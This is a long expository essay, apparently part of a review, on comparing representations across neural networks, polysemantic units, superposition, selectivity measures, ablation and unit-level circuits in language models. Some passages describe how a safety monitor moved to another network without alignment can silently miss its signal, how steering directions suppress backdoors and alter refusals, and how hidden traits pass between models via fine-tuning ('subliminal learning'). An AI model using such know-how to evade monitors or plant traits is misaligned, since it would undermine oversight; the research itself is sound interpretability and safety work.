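Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Laakso and Cottrell's method for matching positions in two neural spaces shows that two brains are in similar states, but does not show, without further argument, that those states have similar contents. The axes of a neural space are neurons, and a position in it records how active each neuron is, whereas the axes of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or weight.

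In one of their examples, a person's concept of a rock has a position on three axes: hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. A second person gives rocks the same position on those axes, but also has a fourth axis for how animate things are, and believes rocks are more animate than turtles. The two people agree on every axis they share, yet we would hesitate to say they have the same concept.

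This is a problem for Churchland's suggestion that we can compare spaces of different sizes by finding one inside the other. It is less of a problem for Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses all of a network's units. If the second person's rocks are far from pebbles and close to turtles, the distances change and the correlation falls.

The measure has more trouble with ordinary differences in knowledge. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who agree about Nebraska, except that one also believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Presumably both can still think about Nebraska. But any belief that affects the patterns also changes some distances, and the measure doesn't determine which changes matter. Philosophers call this the collateral information problem. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information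 Challenge*, argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations can't be used to solve it.

Equal distances also can't be enough for equal content for a simpler reason. A network could receive pictures of an apple, a pear and a brick and give them exactly the patterns that network A gives to the cat, the dog and the truck. The distances would be identical, but the first pattern would represent an apple in one network and a cat in the other. Laakso and Cottrell avoid such cases by labeling each pattern with the input that produced it before they compare distances, so their comparison already depends on what causes each pattern.

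Churchland thought the labels might be unnecessary, because two solids would generally fit together in only one way. This is true of networks A and B, whose three distances all differ. But in a fully collapsed classifier, every class mean is equally far from every other, so with ten classes, all 3,628,800 ways of pairing one such network's means with another's fit equally well. In *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis and the Elimination of the Mental*, Calvo Garzón (1999) defends a related conclusion, that similarity between networks allows more than one translation between them.

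If causes are needed, they might also be enough. Causal theories hold that a state represents whatever causes it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts them with "picture" theories, which appeal to similarity between a representation and its object. If causes determine what the axis for redness represents, Fodor and Lepore see no reason why they shouldn't also determine what the pattern for dogs represents, without reference to neighbouring patterns.

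Causes don't seem to fully determine what a pattern represents either. Suppose two copies of network A have the same patterns for the same inputs, but one has the readout (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1). The first readout separates animals from trucks, and the second picks out the dog. Churchland and Sejnowski tie the "aboutness" of a neural state to its role in the rest of the system and to what the animal needs to know. On that view, the two copies may represent different things even though their patterns have the same causes and the same distances from one another.

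Two networks can also use their hidden patterns in the same way when the distances between those patterns differ. Network A and its stretched copy give the same outputs for the same inputs, but their distances are negatively correlated. So I think Laakso and Cottrell answered the narrower half of the 1992 challenge. They showed that we can compare two networks without matching their axes, but a match in relative position is only one piece of evidence that the contents match.

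Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similar content could replace identical content. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without one, but the difference matters a great deal to someone standing there. Engineers face the same problem when they connect two networks. A small error in matching the networks' patterns can be ruinous if it lies along a direction that the next layer uses, and harmless otherwise.

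### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) turned the idea of relative position into a method in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*. Instead of comparing two finished networks, they changed the description that one part of a network passes to the next:

1. Choose a set of inputs, called anchors, that both networks can process.
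2. Record each network's activation patterns for the anchors.
3. For any other input, calculate the cosine of the angle between its pattern and each anchor's pattern in the same network.
4. Use this list of cosines in place of the pattern. The list has one entry per anchor, however many units the layer has.
5. Train the later part of one network on these lists. It can then also receive lists from the early part of another network.

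With the cat and the truck as anchors, networks A and B give the following lists.

| Input | Pattern in A | Pattern in B | Cosine with cat (both networks) | Cosine with truck (both networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −1 |
| Dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1 | 1 |

For the dog in B, for example, the cosine with the cat is 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, since all the patterns have length 1. A's and B's lists are identical because a rotation doesn't change angles. A readout with weights (1, 0) gives the correct scores of 1, 0.8 and −1 on A's lists, and the same scores on B's without adjustment.

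The cat and the truck are poor anchors, however, because they point in opposite directions. The second cosine is always the first with its sign reversed, so it adds no information. A wolf at (0.8, −0.6) in network A would have the same list as the dog, although the two patterns are 1.2 apart. If we use the cat and the dog as anchors instead, the dog's list is (0.8, 1) and the wolf's is (0.8, 0.28). To keep all the information about direction, we need as many anchors pointing in independent directions as the patterns have dimensions.

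The method also removes only some of the differences between networks. In the stretched copy of A, the cosine between the dog and the cat falls from 0.8 to 0.13, so the readout scores the dog far too low. Cosines don't capture the length of a pattern, so the method loses information if a network uses length to represent something.

Moschella and colleagues connected encoders and decoders that were trained separately. The anchors can be different inputs as long as they correspond, so a text and its translation can serve as one anchor for models of two languages. But someone has to supply those pairs. The decoder also has to be trained on cosine similarities to the anchors, so the method can't be applied to a finished network whose later layers take ordinary activations.

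### Stitching two networks together

For finished networks, researchers use model stitching. They keep the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, freeze both, and train a small connecting layer between them. To stitch B's hidden layer to A's readout, the connecting layer can rotate the patterns back:

new unit 1 = 0.6 × (unit 1) + 0.8 × (unit 2)

new unit 2 = −0.8 × (unit 1) + 0.6 × (unit 2)

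This takes B's dog from (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.6), as in A. But A's readout uses only the first unit, so the scores would be just as good if the second line were zero or random. When researchers train the connecting layer on the task, success shows only that the later layers received what they needed. The connecting layer can also undo a stretch by dividing by 10, so stitching can succeed between networks with very different distances.

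In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together classifiers that relied on different properties of their inputs. They also stitched networks trained on other tasks and other kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. If the early part provides a separate cluster for each class, a connecting layer can move each cluster to where the later layers will classify it correctly, whatever the clusters represented. Good performance therefore shows that the parts of a stitched network are compatible, but those parts may have represented different things.

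### Translating embeddings without pairs

Anchors and stitching both rely on knowing which inputs correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between text embeddings without this knowledge. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a whole passage, often so that a search engine can find similar passages. They had embeddings from two models, but they knew of no passage that was in both sets and had no access to one of the models.

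Networks A and B show why this is possible. Suppose we know the names of A's three patterns but not of B's. We can still name B's patterns using only the distances between them, which are 0.63, 1.90 and 2. In A, the cat is the only pattern involved in both the shortest and the longest distance, so the pattern with the same property in B must be the cat. Similarly, the dog is the pattern involved in the two shorter distances, and the truck is the one involved in the two longer distances.

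With many thousands of points, nobody can check every possible pairing. Jha and colleagues instead trained networks to map each model's embeddings into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. Training rewarded translations that resembled real embeddings from the other model, preserved the distances between passages, and returned to the starting point when translated back. The translations were close to the other model's actual embeddings of the same passages.

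This matters for privacy because someone who obtains only a database of embeddings could translate them into the space of a familiar model and then infer what the documents were about. The result is also striking practical support for the idea behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, although the models all learned from text that people wrote.

The method depends on the shape being distinctive and nearly the same in both models. In the three-point example, the distances from the truck to the cat and to the dog differ by only about 5%. If B's distances deviated from A's by more than that, we could easily swap the cat and the dog. Judging by the results of You and colleagues, distances seem to differ by much more than 5% between vision and language models. More points help because errors in different distances partly cancel, but no number of points is enough if the shape is symmetrical.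 In a collapsed classifier, a translation could preserve every distance between class means and still take cats to trucks. The distances alone would not reveal the mistake, so even a few known pairs are valuable as a check.

### Moving probes and steering directions

Many tools for interpreting or controlling a network depend on its placement. A monitor is a probe that runs while the network is in use and flags certain inputs or behaviour. A steering direction is a list of numbers that an engineer adds to a layer's activations to change what the network does. Engineers can't assume that either will work on a separately trained network without first aligning the two networks' activations, even if both networks have the same design, data and accuracy.

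The same direction can have different effects in two networks, as A and B show. Adding (0, 1) to A's hidden layer doesn't change its output, because A's readout, (1, 0), gives the second unit zero weight. Adding (0, 1) to B's hidden layer raises its output by 0.8, because B's readout is (0.6, 0.8). If we first rotate the direction by 53 degrees, it becomes (−0.8, 0.6), and its effect on B is −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, as it was in A.

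In a large network, an unaligned direction is more likely to have very little effect. Two random directions in a layer of n units typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for 4,096 units. A monitor moved to a second network without alignment would therefore detect almost none of the signal it was built for. If its readings stayed below the alarm threshold, this failure would look the same as an absence of problems.

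Directions found in one model can work in another if the two activation spaces are first aligned. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) trained mappings between the activation spaces of different models and used them to transfer steering directions, in experiments with the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The transferred directions could suppress backdoors (harmful behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off) and change whether a model refused harmful requests. This supports the claim that the models share usable structure, but the directions had to pass through a learned mapping first.

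Even a good mapping can't carry over a reading of one network if the other network solves the task differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test for this that doesn't require anyone to work out what either network is doing:

1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that have no effect on its performance of the task.
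2. Measure how well a linear map relates the network's patterns to those of its own variants, and to those of the other network.
3. Count how often its own variants are closer. The score is 0 if they always are, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, as we would expect if both networks use the same method.

Sun and Toneva first tried the comparison on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it by hand, four that sorted the list and two that counted, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

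Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which, for instance, John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different mechanisms for this task. The average scores within the families were 0.73 and 0.92, while the average between them was 0.13. Some pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why.

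This evidence suggests that a finding about a small Pythia model is more likely to apply to a large Pythia model than to a GPT-2 model. But the models within each family also share training data and a tokenizer, so the scores may not reflect the mechanism alone. Sun and Toneva didn't move any probes between the models, and their result covers only one simple task.

### Models with a common ancestor

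Fine-tuning trains a finished model further for a new purpose. Unlike two models trained separately, two models fine-tuned from the same original start with the same weights. The original model's training has already determined what each unit or direction represents. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, and nothing in it favors reordering the units or rotating a whole layer. We should therefore expect unit 300 to do much the same thing in both fine-tuned models, and a probe fitted to one may work on the other without alignment.

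Continued training changes a network's placement much less than retraining from a different seed does. Nandan and colleagues' results also support this, since most universal units stayed universal as training went on, but few units have a close counterpart under another seed.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a stranger effect of shared ancestry in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers with no apparent connection to owls. A second model fine-tuned on these numbers acquired the same preference. The effect didn't appear when the two models had different ancestors. A likely explanation is that learning to imitate the first model's outputs moves the second model's weights in the direction that produced the trait, and this direction has the same effect only if both models started from the same weights.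 The experiment tested outputs rather than probes, but it shows how much two models can share through their starting weights.

A probe fitted on one model may not work on another, even if the two share an ancestor. If fine-tuning turns the relevant direction by 20 degrees, the old probe still picks up 94% of the signal (the cosine of 20 degrees), but a turn of 60 degrees leaves only half. Fine-tuning can also add new behaviour that the probe wasn't fitted to detect. Before relying on the old probe, researchers can test it on labelled examples from the new model, and refit or align it if its accuracy has fallen.

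## What a single hidden unit can and cannot show

A hidden unit can have a clear role in a particular trained network, even though a different random seed would probably have given it a different one. One unit in NETtalk, for example, responded only to vowels. When a unit's role is unclear, the usual reason is that it responds to several kinds of input that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

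*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea that one unit can respond to unrelated things in machine learning models to work on vision networks from 2016 and 2017. One early example was a unit that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Its value alone isn't enough to tell whether a picture shows an animal or a car, although the network may still distinguish them using other units. This mixing has two well-developed explanations, which call for different remedies.

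### More features than units

The superposition hypothesis is that a layer can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested this by training small networks to pass a list of features through a narrower hidden layer and then recover it. Each feature has its own direction in the hidden layer. An input's pattern is the sum of its features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of the pattern with the feature's direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU.

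With three equally important and equally rare features and two hidden units, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between directions:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The overlap between A and B is their dot product, 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which is the cosine of 120 degrees. The other two pairs have the same overlap. If the bias is zero and every feature present has the value 1, the network recovers the following:

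| Features present | Hidden pattern | Dot products with A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the overlap does no harm, because the ReLU removes the two values of −0.5. Without the ReLU those errors would remain, and a purely linear network never benefits from superposition. When two features occur together, each comes out at half strength, and when three do, they cancel completely.

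Whether this arrangement gives a lower error depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. Any given pair occurs without the third feature with probability p²(1 − p), and the squared error is then 0.5. All three occur together with probability p³, and the squared error is then 3. Since there are three pairs, the expected error is 3 × 0.5 × p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The network could instead give A and B a unit each and always output C's average value, for an expected error of p(1 − p).

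| How often each feature is present | Error with the triangle | Error without C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

The two options are equally good when p is 1/3. When p is 1%, the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller, because rare features almost never occur together.

In the triangle, unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 to two of them. Rotating the layer wouldn't produce a unit that responds to only one feature, since an axis can be at right angles to only one of the three directions. Each feature still has a definite direction, so the layer can be orderly even though neither unit has a simple meaning.

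The trained networks behaved as this reasoning predicts. A network with two hidden units and five features of unequal importance kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. When the features were equally important and each was present 5% of the time, the directions of all five formed a regular pentagon.

The hidden layer in these networks had no activation function, so nothing favoured lining features up with single units. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 ReLU hidden units to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. Representing a feature without mixing it with others takes two units, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were common, each unit responded to one feature. As they became rarer, more units responded to a mixture of features, and over a range of frequencies the same network had both kinds of unit.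 The single-feature units tended to respond to the most important features. Many of the mixed units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from that one feature, while their weaker ones came from a mixture.

Elhage and colleagues argue that language models should benefit from superposition because so much of the information they store is rarely relevant. A person with a modest public profile may come up less than once in a million tokens. But they chose the features in their experiments themselves, and they say it is very unclear how much of what they found applies to real networks. Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls "feature" a somewhat fuzzy concept and notes that we can confidently call a unit polysemantic when the features it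 combines are independent and don't interact in the process that generated the data.

### Mixing by chance

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show that a hidden unit can come to respond to several features even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. They trained networks to reproduce single features, with a penalty on the sum of absolute hidden activations. Each feature started with a small random weight on every unit.

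Training strengthens the weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. If weights of 0.3 and 0.1 both grow by 20% and then lose 0.04, they become 0.32 and 0.08. The larger weight keeps growing and the smaller one shrinks to zero, so the unit that starts with the largest weight for the feature usually ends up representing it.

With m units, the probability that two features start with their largest weight on the same unit is 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the unit. If they have opposite signs, both can stay. For example, the unit might be at 1 for dogs and −1 for airplanes, and the ReLU at the output keeps the two apart. Since n features form about n²/2 pairs and half of the collisions have opposite signs, we should expect about n²/(4m) mixed units.

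*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the same work, describes tests with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units. The results roughly matched the formula, which predicts 64 mixed units in the narrowest layer and 4 in the widest. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 units. Widening a layer is therefore a poor way to remove this kind of mixing, though it does remove the need for superposition once there are as many units as features. The report suggests, but doesn't test, copying a mixed unit, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy and training further, so that each copy might take over one feature.

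Such mixing did unusually little harm here because each input in the training data contained only one feature, so dogs and airplanes never appeared together. If they had, the unit's activity would have been 1 − 1 = 0 and the network would have missed both, and training to reduce those errors would have tended to separate them. It isn't known how much of the mixing in real networks arises this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a unit's mixed responses don't show what caused them. Evidence for superposition has to show that more features can be recovered from a layer than it has units.

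Some apparent mixing comes from the researcher's categories. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that inputs that seem to involve different concepts may share a word. For example, a unit that is active on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money looks mixed if we sort the texts by topic, but it may be responding only to the word.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a unit as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active units for more than one class. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the most active units for one class of film review were also among the most active for the other. We would expect 30% by chance, and a unit that responds only to words about films would be on both lists. The overlap shows that the units don't separate the two classes well, but not that they have several unrelated roles.

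### The strongest examples

Labelling a unit by its strongest examples can make a unit that responds to several kinds of input seem to respond to only one. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the label can also depend on where the examples come from. They studied BERT, an early transformer language model, using 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

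For unit 221 in the last layer, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in one of the Wikipedia sets began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had seen only one collection could have confidently given the unit a label that didn't fit the others.

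To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
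| Ten at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were real in the sense that random sentences rarely had them. But random directions had them as often as units did, and each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how the layer arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a theme, but a different one in each collection.

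They also checked whether words became steadily more or less common as a unit's activity rose. This was true of 27% of unit-word pairs in novels and 22.7% in one set of Wikipedia sentences. About 6% changed in the same direction in both, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the two collections were unrelated. Some meanings therefore carry over from one kind of text to another, but most patterns seem to be specific to one collection.

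This is strong evidence against trusting top examples from a single source. It's weaker evidence against finding meaning in single units generally, because the 768 "neurons" in this experiment were positions in BERT's final output, not hidden units in its feed-forward layers. No activation function acts on these positions one by one, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions.

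### One unit, several selectivity scores

A selectivity measure scores a unit with a number instead of relying on the reader's impression, but different measures can give completely different results for the same unit. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several of them. The following invented unit shows how much their results can differ.

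Of 100,000 pictures, 1,000 show lamps. The unit's activity is 10 for 60 of the lamp pictures and zero for the other 940. It is 5 for 990 of the 99,000 pictures without lamps and zero for the rest.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of lamps among the 60 strongest pictures | 1.00 |
| Class selectivity | (mean for lamps − mean for the rest) / (sum of the two means) = (0.6 − 0.05)/0.65 | 0.85 |
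| Maximum informedness | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, at the best threshold = 6% − 0% | 0.06 |
| Localist test | Whether every lamp activates the unit more than every other picture | Fails |

This unit misses 94% of the lamps, even though it is a perfect lamp detector by precision, and earlier work had required a precision of only 0.75. Precision counts only the pictures that activate the unit most strongly. Class selectivity can be high even if most lamps don't activate the unit, as long as other pictures activate it even less on average.

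Gale and colleagues applied such measures to 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. They found that precision and class selectivity gave misleadingly high estimates. Even the most selective units missed many pictures of their class, responded to many pictures of other classes, or both. The same was true of units that *Network Dissection* had labelled object detectors in two other networks. They conclude that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

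That conclusion depends on what counts as an object. ImageNet has a thousand classes, including many breeds of dog, so a unit that responded to every dog's face would raise false alarms for any one breed. It would fail as a detector for that breed but still have a clear role. High informedness can also mislead. Each class has about 720 of the pictures, so a unit that caught all of them with a false-alarm rate of 1% would have an informedness of 0.99. But it would also respond to about 7,200 other pictures, so only one response in eleven would be correct.

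Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, compared selectivity measures across many more networks and found that the common ones can't capture the full range of selectivity. Some score nearly every unit low, while others score nearly every unit high. Martin also included units that are selectively off, meaning they are inactive for one class. Measures based only on high activity miss these units.

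Martin also found, as Vankov and Bowers did, that selectivity rose when similar inputs required similar outputs. But needing to keep several items active at once, which Bowers and colleagues had linked to units for single letters and words, did not lead to more highly selective units.

### Silencing units

Selectivity describes what activates a unit, and ablation tests whether the network's answers depend on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that a unit's selectivity and its importance to the network can be quite different. They set units to zero, one at a time or in growing random groups, in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and measured how much performance fell.

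Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels broke down after losing fewer units than networks trained on the true labels did. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of one design, all trained on the true labels, the five that did best on new images withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks, the rank correlation between this robustness and test accuracy was 0.914. Networks that generalise well therefore seem to depend less on small groups of units.

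Morcos and colleagues then compared each unit's class selectivity with the damage done by removing that unit alone. In the MNIST networks, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted the damage. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. They concluded that methods based on analysing highly selective units may be misleading.

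*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* replied that damage to overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. In a network with a thousand classes, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers measured each class separately, they found that removing one unit often severely reduced accuracy on a few classes, and that selectivity predicted reasonably well which units mattered to particular classes. This reply works well for ImageNet but less well for CIFAR-10, where losing one of the ten classes would lower overall accuracy by up to 10 percentage points and would be hard to overlook.

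Redundancy may explain more of the CIFAR-10 result. If either of two units can do the same job alone, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that the reply to Morcos and colleagues confirmed their findings for single units, but that removing many units together suggested selectivity was beneficial. It also cites work in which units selective for edge orientation mattered more than other units. A unit can be important because it responds to a feature such as an edge, even if it isn't selective for any class.

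Removing units from a trained network can't show whether it needed selective units in the first place. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training loss that penalised class selectivity. The networks didn't need to learn class selectivity to perform well, and in some cases it impaired them. But this doesn't make the selective units in an ordinary network any harder to interpret, or show that the network doesn't use them.

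The effect of an ablation also depends on what replaces the unit's activity. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average did more harm than setting it to zero. Martin silenced units and recorded which class this harmed most. A unit's importance for a class was weakly related to its selectivity for that class, but the class harmed most was rarely the one the unit was most selective for.

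### Descriptions written by a model

Language models have too many units for people to describe by hand, so researchers have other language models write the descriptions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used descriptions that the research lab Transluce had produced for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each unit, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions. A second model, trained as a simulator, predicted the unit's activations from each description, and Transluce kept the description that gave the most accurate predictions.

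*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) argues that an earlier method of this type turns interpretation into a black box again, because the explanation comes from a second model's predictions. The simulator's score partly addresses this objection by comparing those predictions with real activations. But choosing the best of 20 descriptions favours those that scored well by chance, so the chosen description needs to be scored again on text not used to choose it.

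The score also covers only what activates the unit, not how the unit affects the output. In the invented network A, unit 2 is at 0.6 for the dog and zero for the cat and the truck, so "active for dogs" predicts its activity perfectly. But the readout is (1, 0), which gives unit 2 a weight of zero, so changing the unit has no effect on the output.

A unit can also respond most strongly to one feature but have its largest effect on the output for another. In one of the absolute-value networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a unit had incoming weights of 2 for one feature and −½ for another, and outgoing weights of ½ and 2 for the same two features. It responded four times as strongly to the first feature, but any change in its activity affected the output for the second four times as much. A second unit cancelled the first feature's unwanted effect on the second feature's output. The inputs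 that activated the unit most strongly would show only the first feature, while steering the unit would mainly change the output for the second.

A description therefore needs to be tested both on whether it predicts the unit's activity on new text and on whether it predicts what happens when someone changes that activity. Arora and colleagues ran the second test on some of the Transluce descriptions as part of a larger argument in favour of units.

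### The case for units

Units in the early layers of vision networks are the best candidates for a clear reading. *Toy Models of Superposition*, despite its emphasis on mixing, says that many early units in the vision network InceptionV1 clearly correspond to features, such as curves. We can also easily test a claim that a unit detects curves by drawing curves at every angle and width, measuring how quickly the response falls as the curve rotates, and checking whether the unit's incoming weights could produce that response. For later layers, the reply to Morcos and colleagues found that the damage from removing single units was concentrated in particular classes.

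Researchers have been more pessimistic about reading single units in language models. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* states that interpretable features are typically combinations of a very large number of units. However, the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports experiments in which early layers mostly held features in superposition, while middle layers included units dedicated to high-level features.

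Since late 2025, researchers have made a stronger case for interpreting single units by studying circuits, the small parts of a network that account for its behaviour on a particular task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. The circuits for several simple tasks often contained units that matched natural concepts, with connections that were easy to interpret. But at a given size, sparser models were less capable. The researchers say such models are extremely expensive to train and deploy, and they don't expect ever to train frontier models this way.

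Arora and colleagues looked for small circuits in ordinary models instead. Their main test used sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" and not "is". They had four sentence templates, each with 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. They searched as follows:

1. For a given input, treat the nonlinear steps of the model as linear by holding their current settings fixed.
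2. Calculate how strongly each unit's activity then affects the difference between the scores for the two verbs.
3. Multiply this by how much the unit's activity differs between the singular and plural sentences.
4. Keep the units with the highest results, and test them in the original model by setting all the others to their average activity.

Their measure of success, faithfulness, is 1 if the chosen units preserve the whole difference between the verbs and 0 if they preserve no more of it than averaging every unit does. If the difference is 6 in the full model, 1 with every unit averaged and 5.5 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is (5.5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.9. They also measure whether averaging the circuit's own units removes the difference.

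In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 feed-forward units, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for nearly perfect results on both measures. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many learned directions. Arora and colleagues attribute earlier failures partly to many researchers' use of each feed-forward layer's output, where the outgoing weights have already mixed the units together. Circuits made from these outputs were about 100 times larger than those made from the units' own activations, where the activation function favors the directions of individual units.

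But the units in a small circuit don't have to be pure. A unit that responds to both plural subjects and cake recipes can work in this circuit because none of the sentences are about cake. The averaging also preserves whatever a template's sentences have in common, so the 200 units account for the choice between singular and plural, not for everything the model does with the sentence. Listing the units also doesn't explain them. When Arora and colleagues kept only the most important connections among the top 1,000 units, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

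### Steering the "Texas" circuit

Arora and colleagues then asked the Instruct version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to the state's capital. The search found 257 important units, not counting 12 that the researchers had excluded by hand. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

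They tested each group by multiplying its activity by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group didn't change the top answer.

The most important "say a capital" unit was in layer 23. It was described as responding to the word "is" when referring to state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activity between zero and twice the normal level on 50 questions of the same kind. Changing this one unit could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. The description correctly identified the context, but only varying the unit's activity showed that it favoured the capital over the state.

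This is good evidence that single units can have an understandable effect in a large language model, but the selection favored this result. The researchers chose the 23 units, 9% of the circuit, because their descriptions made sense, and also chose the multiplier for each group. Some descriptions fit only loosely. One of the two units in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words ending in "un". The evidence would be more convincing if applying the same multipliers to random groups of equally active units didn't change the answers in the same way. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

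### What a claim about a unit needs

"This unit represents lamps" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Lamps activate the unit | Hit and false-alarm rates on new images from more than one source |
| Little else activates it | Examples from its whole range of activity, including weak responses |
| The unit is a better place to look than other directions | A higher score than random directions in the same layer |
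| The network uses it to recognise lamps | A larger effect on answers about lamps than on other answers when the unit is changed, alone and together with similar units |
| The network needed such a unit | Worse performance after training that prevents one from forming |
| Other networks have one too | A close match in networks trained from other seeds, compared with matches after random rotation |

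A unit can pass any of these tests and fail another. The effect on answers matters most to anyone who wants to predict or change what the network does. It is best to state the predicted effect before changing the unit. For a unit labeled "lamp", the prediction might be that raising its activity makes the network more likely to report a lamp, lowering it makes this less likely, and neither changes answers about chairs. If answers about chairs change just as much, the label is wrong or incomplete, even if the top examples fit it well.

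By these standards, we can say that Llama uses the unit in layer 23 to answer with a capital in one type of question, which asks for the capital of the state that contains a given city. To call it a unit for capitals, we would also need to know what else activates it and what it does in texts unrelated to geography.

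## Whether learned directions escape the problem

If single units mix unrelated features, other directions in the same layer may be easier to read. Since about 2023, the main tool for finding them has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations of the first. Which units carry a feature makes no difference, because if we rotate the whole layer, the best autoencoder for it rotates in the same way. But an autoencoder, like the first network, starts from random weights, and the directions it finds may depend on them.

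### How a sparse autoencoder works

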